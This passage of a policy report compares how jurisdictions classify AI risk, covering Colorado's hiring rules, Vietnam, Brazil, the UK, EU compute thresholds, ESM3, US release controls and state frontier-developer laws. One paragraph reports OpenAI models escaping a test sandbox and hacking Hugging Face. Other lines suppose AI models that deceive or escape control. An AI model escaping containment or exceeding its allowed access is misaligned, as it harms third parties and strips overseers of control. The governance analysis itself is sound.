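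Colorado exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. The version of the CV tool that only reformats applications should therefore be exempt, as it probably is in the EU. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy prohibits using it for them. The office assistant advertised with a picture of a manager shortlisting applicants would not meet these conditions in Colorado either.

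"Materially influence" is hard to prove because it depends on what a recruiter was thinking. The attorney general's interim draft rules of 6 October 2026 would therefore presume material influence whenever the output is about the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, written by a law firm for employers about an earlier draft, concluded that the presumption would apply if a recruiter looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

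In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger it, so a more accurate tool would trigger it more often. The objection has some force, but the presumption only settles who must produce the evidence, and the employer has records that the applicant lacks. The retailer that reads 20 CVs out of 400 could not rebut it for the applicant ranked 340th, but it could if its recruiters had read all 400 before seeing the ranking and kept notes.

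The same tool can therefore be covered at one company and exempt at another. California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, have a higher threshold for coverage. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, which it does not do if a reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

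A Colorado company that uses a covered tool must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and let the person correct wrong data. It must also offer human review, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Nobody registers or approves the tool. Only the attorney general enforces these duties, and the legislature budgeted for an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee to do the work, so complaints will presumably matter more than inspections. The attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January, but none appear to be out as of early December.

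### Tiers in Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026. Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says that it takes many of its concepts from the EU's Act. The Vietnamese law, however, has three tiers: high, medium and low. Providers must classify their systems before deployment. W.Media's *Vietnam's new AI law comes into force* (2026) reports that the tiers depend on a system's impact on human rights, safety and security, and on its field of use. The medium tier resembles the EU's transparency class because it covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI.

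Vietnam's National Assembly left much of the detail to the government. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*, a decree with criteria for high and medium risk has applied since 1 May 2026. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins also describes a draft decision in which the prime minister would identify high-risk systems. Such a list is much easier to update than the EU's, but it gives providers less certainty because a system's class could change at short notice.

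Brazil's risk tiers are only proposed, in Bill 2338 of 2023. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, and in 2025 the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee to examine it. The Senate's text bans uses that pose "excessive risk", such as social scoring by public authorities, and lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, access to essential services and self-driving vehicles. Regulators could add further uses. Senators removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list shortly before the vote, so the list reflects political bargaining as well as risk.

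### The UK's sector regulators

The UK has no general class of high-risk AI. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest decisions. It asked existing regulators to apply them within their own fields but did not write them into law. For example, the medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software, and the financial regulator deals with banks' credit models. Each has years of experience in its field, which a new AI authority would have to acquire.

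The CV tool is a harder case, because no single regulator is responsible for recruitment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces discrimination law. When the ICO audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools, it found that some let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. It made almost 300 recommendations in November 2024. A regulator can evidently find serious problems without a risk tier, but only if it chooses to look and the problem falls within its remit. Data protection law mostly doesn't cover whether a tool's ranking predicts who will be a good shop worker.

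### List, score or sector?

Vendors can read a fixed list before writing any code, but the list can become outdated, as the EU's has with companion chatbots. South Korea and Vietnam reduce this problem by leaving details to decrees, although companies then have less warning.

A scoring system can distinguish between AI systems that a list of categories would group together, because it can account for how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. But someone has to choose the weights, and every threshold gives the person filling in the form a reason to adjust their answers to land on the preferred side. Canada's version seems workable largely because the government assesses its own systems and publishes the results. A vendor scoring a product it wants to sell would have a stronger motive to shade its answers and could cite trade secrets to avoid disclosing them.

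Supporters of sector regulators argue that risk depends on context, since the same model's wrong answer has different consequences in a bank than in a clinic. Opponents point out that activities such as hiring cut across sectors, and that no single regulator oversees every use of a general-purpose product. Colorado's test also depends on context, down to the individual decision, but a developer can't tell in advance which customers will rely too heavily on its system's output.

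For products on the open market, the best balance is probably a list combined with a right to ask the regulator, as long as the regulator also looks for companies that never ask. The table compares the six regimes.

| Regime | Trigger | Who classifies | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A federal system makes or supports an administrative decision | The department, by questionnaire | Peer reviewers at higher levels, the Treasury Board Secretariat and public readers | Duties that rise over four levels |
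| South Korea | Use in a listed sector with a significant effect on life, safety or rights | The company, or the ministry on request | Ministry of Science and ICT | Explanation, user protection, human oversight, records |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | An output materially influences a consequential decision | The companies that build and use the tool | Attorney general | Notice, explanation of adverse outcomes, correction, human review |
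| Vietnam | Impact on rights, safety and security, and field of use | The provider | Ministry of Science and Technology | Strictest duties for high risk, transparency for medium |
| Brazil, if the Senate's bill becomes law | A listed use, or one that regulators add | The company, under regulators' rules | Data protection authority and sector regulators | A ban, or impact assessment and oversight |
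| UK | Existing law on the activity | Nobody assigns a general class | The regulator for that field | Whatever that law requires |

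## How are general-purpose models classified?

Canada's questionnaire, Colorado's test and the EU's list of high-risk uses all base classification on what an AI system does. That approach doesn't work for the laboratory in the CV example, because its model has no fixed use. The model would fall into several tiers at once, and those tiers would change whenever a customer found a new use for it.

It would also come too late for some dangers. A criminal who downloads a model to learn how to make a virus more infectious won't declare an intended purpose. Legislators have therefore looked for a property of the model itself that someone can check before release. They have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

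### The EU's two thresholds

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not specify how much generality is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore provide a rule of thumb. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

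The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a lot of data. Its estimates for eight models of roughly that size ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

The criterion is only indicative. A speech transcription model is not general-purpose, even if trained with 10^24 FLOP, if it can do nothing else well. In exceptional cases, a model that does not meet the criterion is still general-purpose because it performs many different tasks competently.

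The EU AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower threshold. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

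Other governments have set higher compute thresholds. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses a compute threshold to impose extra safety duties, separate from its high-impact category. The November 2025 draft of the act's decree set that threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

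### Estimating training compute

For many language models, a provider can estimate training compute (C) from the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D), which are words or pieces of words:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations a computer does per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

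If a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is far above the threshold for a general-purpose model but below the threshold for systemic risk. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. With 15 trillion tokens, a model crosses that threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if the company trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

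The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would overstate the compute.

A provider can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed used. For Nvidia's H100 chip, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. An outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company rented, and for how long, can therefore check the company's compute claim.

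The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. The 70-billion-parameter model would stay below the threshold even if its true figure were 30% higher, but a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 could have a true figure of almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. This margin gives companies close to the threshold some room to choose their own class.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that its model will cross it. Companies reserve chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the main training run. The company planning the 405-billion-parameter model would have to report it before the model was trained. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway and, since August 2026, fine the provider.

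When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It might use actual or forecast benchmark results to argue that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safeguards are not a valid argument. In the Commission's view, good filters help the provider manage the risk, but the model still poses it. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model is no longer classified as posing systemic risk, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

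Some of a laboratory's own testing remains outside the Act even after early notification. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

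### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model that falls below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's parameters, training data and compute, its types of input and output, its benchmark results and autonomy, and how widely people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

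A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. No official list appears to be public as of early December 2026.

### The case for counting compute

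Before a model exists, a regulator can measure its compute more easily than its danger. Toner and Fist set out the argument for classifying models by compute after workshops that two Washington think tanks held in 2023. For a given type of model, more training compute usually means greater capability, and compute is fairly easy to define and verify. Training a frontier model already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempted small developers without a separate rule about company size.

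Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. A rule based only on parameter count would encourage companies to train smaller models for longer, which often improves their performance anyway.

Toner and Fist nevertheless doubted that compute could serve as the only criterion for long. They compared it to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led people to split large payments into smaller ones. AI companies might likewise find creative ways to account for their training compute. Article 51 at least treats its compute threshold as a presumption, so the Commission can exclude a model above it or include one below it.

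### Better algorithms, distillation and reasoning

As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A fixed compute threshold will therefore miss models that would have counted as frontier models when legislators set it. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "parent". This causes the threshold to miss more models, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the parent.

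Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The provider must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including any data it discards. If the 405-billion-parameter model generated one trillion of the tokens, that adds about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although training the larger model took 3.8 × 10^25. The Commission may still cover some of these students, because it treats later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. This reasoning is harder to apply to a company that distils a competitor's model.

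In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. Laboratories use it to train models to reason at length. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned in January 2025 that capability was coming less from ever-larger initial training runs. He thought the EU's cutoff might miss the new sources unless officials interpreted "cumulative" compute quite broadly. Six months later the Commission did so, telling providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Most reinforcement learning should therefore count, but the simple formula doesn't capture it, so a provider has to rely more on records of chip use.

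Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute that a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the objection is serious because a customer can buy more computing time long after the provider has settled the model's class. A training threshold can't fix this problem, though evaluators could test models with ample compute.

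When a developer merges existing models, the Commission includes the compute used to train them in the new model's total. It applies a separate one-third rule to companies that modify another provider's model, for example by retraining it.

### The argument over ESM3

The two thresholds suit language models best. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is a family of protein models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which lets researchers design proteins that don't exist in nature. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that the Commission should designate it as one, even though its training took only about 10^24 FLOP.

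One paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and concludes that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. The Act's explanatory text mentions lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk, and Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a relevant input or output. A model can therefore be designated as having systemic risk even if it was trained with little compute.

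The Commission can only designate a model that is already general-purpose, and ESM3 may not qualify. The test in the Commission's guidelines is whether a model can generate language, images or video, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 is general because designing, predicting and annotating proteins are distinct tasks, and because recital 98 of the Act treats models with at least a billion parameters as general. They want the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of the Act and then revise the guidelines. The guidelines already leave some room for this, because a model that fails the test can still qualify if it is exceptionally general.

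The evidence of danger is weaker than the legal argument. The team rated the seven steps by its own judgement from ESM3's documentation, without running experiments, and it acknowledges that other researchers think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

Their compute figure also looks wrong for the version that worries them most, the smallest ESM3, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that anyone can download for research. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but with the 771 billion tokens they report, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which is available only through a service with safety filters. If so, the open model falls below even the 10^23 threshold. This weakens the case that it is general-purpose under the guidelines, but it strengthens the wider point that compute is a poor guide to the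 dangers of a biology model.

Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model directly. An amendment would be slow, but it seems better than stretching "general-purpose" to cover proteins, which could also bring in harmless scientific models.

### Testing capability and measuring reach

Regulators could instead classify models by their capabilities. Tests of hacking skill or biological knowledge would identify a capable distilled model that falls below a compute threshold, and would exclude a large but mediocre one. However, nobody can run these tests until training is well advanced, and the results depend on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. A company that chooses its own tests also has a reason to choose easy ones.

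The AI Act already classifies general-purpose models by capability in principle, using compute as a proxy. The Commission can add benchmarks through secondary legislation, and in its guidelines it left open whether to use them for the lower threshold too. The JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house research service, assembled a pool of experts whose six reports examine compute thresholds and other ways to categorise models.

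Regulators could also classify models by their reach. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the AI Act overlooks smaller models on which many institutions depend. If hundreds of employers screened applicants with tools built on the same small model, its bias could exclude the same people from many jobs. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By October 2026 the Commission had designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that law, but the designation covers the service, not how OpenAI trains the models behind it.

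Regulators can count a model's users only after its release, and classifying models by that count would miss one that a single person used to build a weapon. Reach affects how many people a fault in the model can harm, while capability affects how much damage one user can do. Annex XIII allows the Commission to consider both, but only by assessing models individually, which takes time and staff.

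### An ageing number

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the models that now exceed 10^25 FLOP. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass this threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. No later decision appears to be public, so the threshold remains at 10^25 FLOP.

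Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical change makes this necessary, and gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because with them models below it can have dangerous capabilities, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper computing brings more ordinary models above it.

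The choice also depends on the purpose of the class. Toner and Fist distinguish models at the cutting edge from models above a fixed level of risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a new model that only matches the best models of 2024 might fall outside the class today. It would still be as useful to a criminal as those models were in 2024, unless defences had improved.

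Staffing is a more practical reason to raise the automatic threshold. Uuk relays that the AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, and tens of notifications, many with rebuttals attached, would take up much of their time. A higher threshold would probably help, as long as the Commission promptly designated dangerous models below it.

### Case-by-case control in the United States

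The US federal government has no published threshold, but in 2026 it began to intervene in individual releases. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The order still sets up classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it is not intended to create a licensing requirement.

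Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic had to withdraw both models from all public use until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The company released the model more widely after the administration reportedly approved it in July.

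The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. In a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the government approves releases, but the report also cites two people who said that officials were now deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Two companies' experiences are a small sample, but companies would find it hard to treat a request as optional when it comes from an agency that has just forced a competitor's product off the market.

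The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) had objected in June that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

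A developer can estimate where its model will fall under the EU thresholds before it rents any chips, but it cannot do this in the United States. The US approach lets officials respond to what a model can do, such as Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws, which a compute figure would not reveal. Officials also have a reason to keep some tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass published ones. But the government could protect the test questions and still publish which models it covers, who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal. Unless it publishes those rules, nobody outside the process can tell whether officials held a model back because it was dangerous or because they disliked its maker.

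## When does the law regulate the company instead of the model or the use?

An AI laboratory can create serious risk without selling anything. It might keep a trained model on a badly protected server, or let an unreleased model run experiments with little supervision. A list of high-risk uses doesn't cover this conduct, and a compute threshold covers it only if the model is large enough. Entity-based regulation applies to a company based on features such as its spending, and can cover everything the company does with AI.

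### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company when it develops the most advanced general-purpose AI. They think five to ten US companies do this. Their proposal doesn't cover single-purpose software, such as programs that process insurance claims.

Their argument starts with the problems of compute thresholds. Small models can be very capable, and legislators must settle many questions before anyone can count compute. Does a failed training run count if the company restarts it from a saved copy? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its later use count as training? If a company uses a covered model to discover a better design, does the law also cover the smaller model it builds with that design? States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be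 covered in one state but not in another.

If a law referred directly to dangerous capabilities, a company could bring itself under the law by testing its model and finding them, which would give it a reason not to test.

Other risks come from the company as a whole rather than any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that the company guarded poorly, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models. One is a skilled autonomous agent that has no dangerous biological data, and the other is much weaker but has the data. Each might seem acceptable alone, but the two together could be dangerous. And if a company uses a flawed model to train new models or monitor its own security, the damage can spread before any customer uses a product.

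Rules about use come too late for these risks, and customers can rarely detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. Such rules can also burden far more companies. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, might have required an employer to complete an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advert. This is a problem with loosely worded use rules more than with use rules in general. Colorado's new law, for instance, covers only outputs that materially influence a decision.

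Ball and Ramakrishnan consider banking a better model for AI regulation than medicine. US regulators approve medicines one product at a time, which works because a drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug riskier after it ships. But a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so many banking rules depend on the characteristics of the bank itself. For example, the Federal Reserve supervises banks with at least $250 billion in assets more closely. An AI developer resembles a bank because it must keep defending its systems against new attacks for as long as people use them.

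Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a model threshold. They expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models.

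The duties could range from regular public disclosures to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them. They do point out that regular disclosure avoids the need for a legal definition of a "new" model, because a company must report every few months on what it has found in all its models.

The argument is stronger on what the duties should cover than on who should have them, because a law can use compute to select companies and still regulate their security and internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this approach as a sensible intermediate step, and California has done roughly this.

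### California's two tests

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, classifies developers by compute and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

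Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased models and manage the risks of using models internally. They must send the state summaries of those internal risks, normally every three months. Whether a developer is covered depends partly on compute, but the duties apply to much of the conduct that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan.

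The law concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover harm from an unfair CV-ranking tool.

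Revenue is an odd measure of that kind of risk. A start-up could raise $4 billion and train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations before it has any customers. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of internal risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it from the start. But revenue is a familiar accounting figure, whereas companies could argue at length about which salaries count as AI research.

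### New York and Illinois

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists them as California, New York and Illinois.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's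 financial services department can write rules under the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The department, which already supervises banks and insurers, will therefore oversee AI developers too.

The third law is Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which applies to frontier companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

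*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state, international and industry frameworks and shows how similar these laws have become. All three states require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks and publish a safety framework, and all three use California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The EU covers more models and more kinds of harm, including violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation.

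The states differ mainly in how outsiders learn of a problem. California and New York let developers decide whether to use outside evaluators, as long as they disclose the choice. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers, but New York's legislators removed that protection, along with a ban on deploying models that pose too high a risk. Developers write the frameworks they must follow, and ARI objects that no law on the books requires their safety practices to be adequate.

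It is hard to tell which companies these laws cover, because outsiders can only estimate the compute behind most models. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. CSIS used these estimates to conclude that California's law would in practice reach only those two companies. But the low count may just reflect missing data, and Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic alongside OpenAI as a company that the similar Illinois law covers.

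*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by California's governor, warned about this problem. It cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, after which few showed any sign of complying. SB 53 at least requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

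### Three invented companies

The choice of trigger matters most for companies that are unusual in some way. The three below are invented.

A laboratory trains a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The laboratory earns $10 billion a year, spends $6 billion on AI research, and uses an unreleased model to automate its own experiments.

A biology firm with 15 employees and $3 million in revenue has used only 10^22 FLOP to train a specialised model that can redesign viruses.

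A bank earns $50 billion a year and spends $400 million of it adapting other companies' models. It downloaded an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and used another 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune it for scoring loan applicants.

| Trigger | Laboratory | Biology firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use: the EU's high-risk list | Only for systems meant for a listed use | No | Yes, for credit scoring |
| Model: the EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption | Yes | No | No, it adds too little compute |
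| Company: $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Yes | No | No |
| Compute and revenue: SB 53's large developers | Yes | No | No |
| Company: $500 million in revenue, with no compute test | Yes | No | Yes |

Applying the use trigger to the bank makes sense because the most likely harm is unfair lending, and the bank controls how it lends. The trigger does little about the laboratory's automated experiments, which SB 53 covers through the reports on internal use.

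A revenue test alone would put the bank in the same class as the laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company thresholds partly because they can cover huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. A headcount test could miss some leading AI developers, which employ relatively few people. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids both problems by counting only spending on general-purpose AI. The bank would probably fall outside it even if it spent $1 billion a year, because a loan-scoring model has a narrow purpose.

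None of the five triggers catches the biology firm, though it may be the most dangerous of the three.

### Objections and replies

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that focused on large, expensive models, warning that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still has a gap for small developers, and its opening findings acknowledge that smaller companies may need further legislation. An earlier draft would have had the attorney general propose ways to manage the risk from such developers, but legislators removed that provision.

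Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that even if dangerous capabilities spread widely, the companies with the most powerful models will still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else, though they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. CSIS recommends letting officials designate smaller developers or models, as the EU can. This seems the best fix available, but it would help with the biology firm only if the power covered specialised models, and the EU's power may not cover them.

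A company might also split itself up so that no part reaches the threshold. Courts and regulators know this tactic from banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and they can treat companies under common control as one. A draft statute by Ball treats a 25% voting stake as control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that evasion would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

SB 53 combines affiliates' revenue but doesn't clearly combine their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The finished model is over the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, but adding a sentence to the statute that combines affiliates' compute would be safer.

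Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to regulate through the developer. SB 53 counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a frontier developer must publish its report when it releases the weights. After that, it can't withdraw the copies and may not know who is using them. The banking analogy doesn't fit an open model, which is more like a drug that has left the factory, except that anyone can alter it. Rules for the developer can still cover its testing, its security before release and its decision to release the weights, but only other laws can deal with what other people do with the model afterwards.

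Finally, regulation may favour large incumbents, which can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. A high threshold exempts start-ups only until they grow, and a company that passes $500 million takes on many new duties the following year. Incumbents also influence those duties. CSIS found that state bills tended to lose their most demanding provisions under industry opposition and ended up close to what leading companies already did. Complying with such a law costs those companies little, while a newcomer has to build its compliance system from scratch.

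### Federal proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined rules for frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws about AI development (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

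The FRONTIER Act starts with the same compute test of 10^26 operations. Higher tiers then depend on what a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). PolicyRisk puts the threshold for a large developer at $1 billion of such spending and more than $50 million in revenue. The very largest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

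The bill counts fine-tuning as development spending, so the hypothetical bank, which spends $1.2 billion over three years, would meet the spending test and be excluded only by the compute test. The start-up with $4 billion and no customers would still avoid the higher tiers because it has no revenue.

The critical commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. It also notes that the bill lacks the whistleblower protections in the June draft. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

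ARI's blueprint would let states set stricter rules. It would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would include the start-up. It would also apply to models that a company uses only internally.

At present, ARI's spending test probably excludes almost no company that meets its compute test. On the European Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours, which would cost $112 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. If the rent fell to 50 cents, the same run would cost $28 million, and the spending test would start to exempt smaller companies. Whether they should be exempt depends on whether a model of that size has become any less dangerous by then.

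## How are duties and information divided along the value chain?

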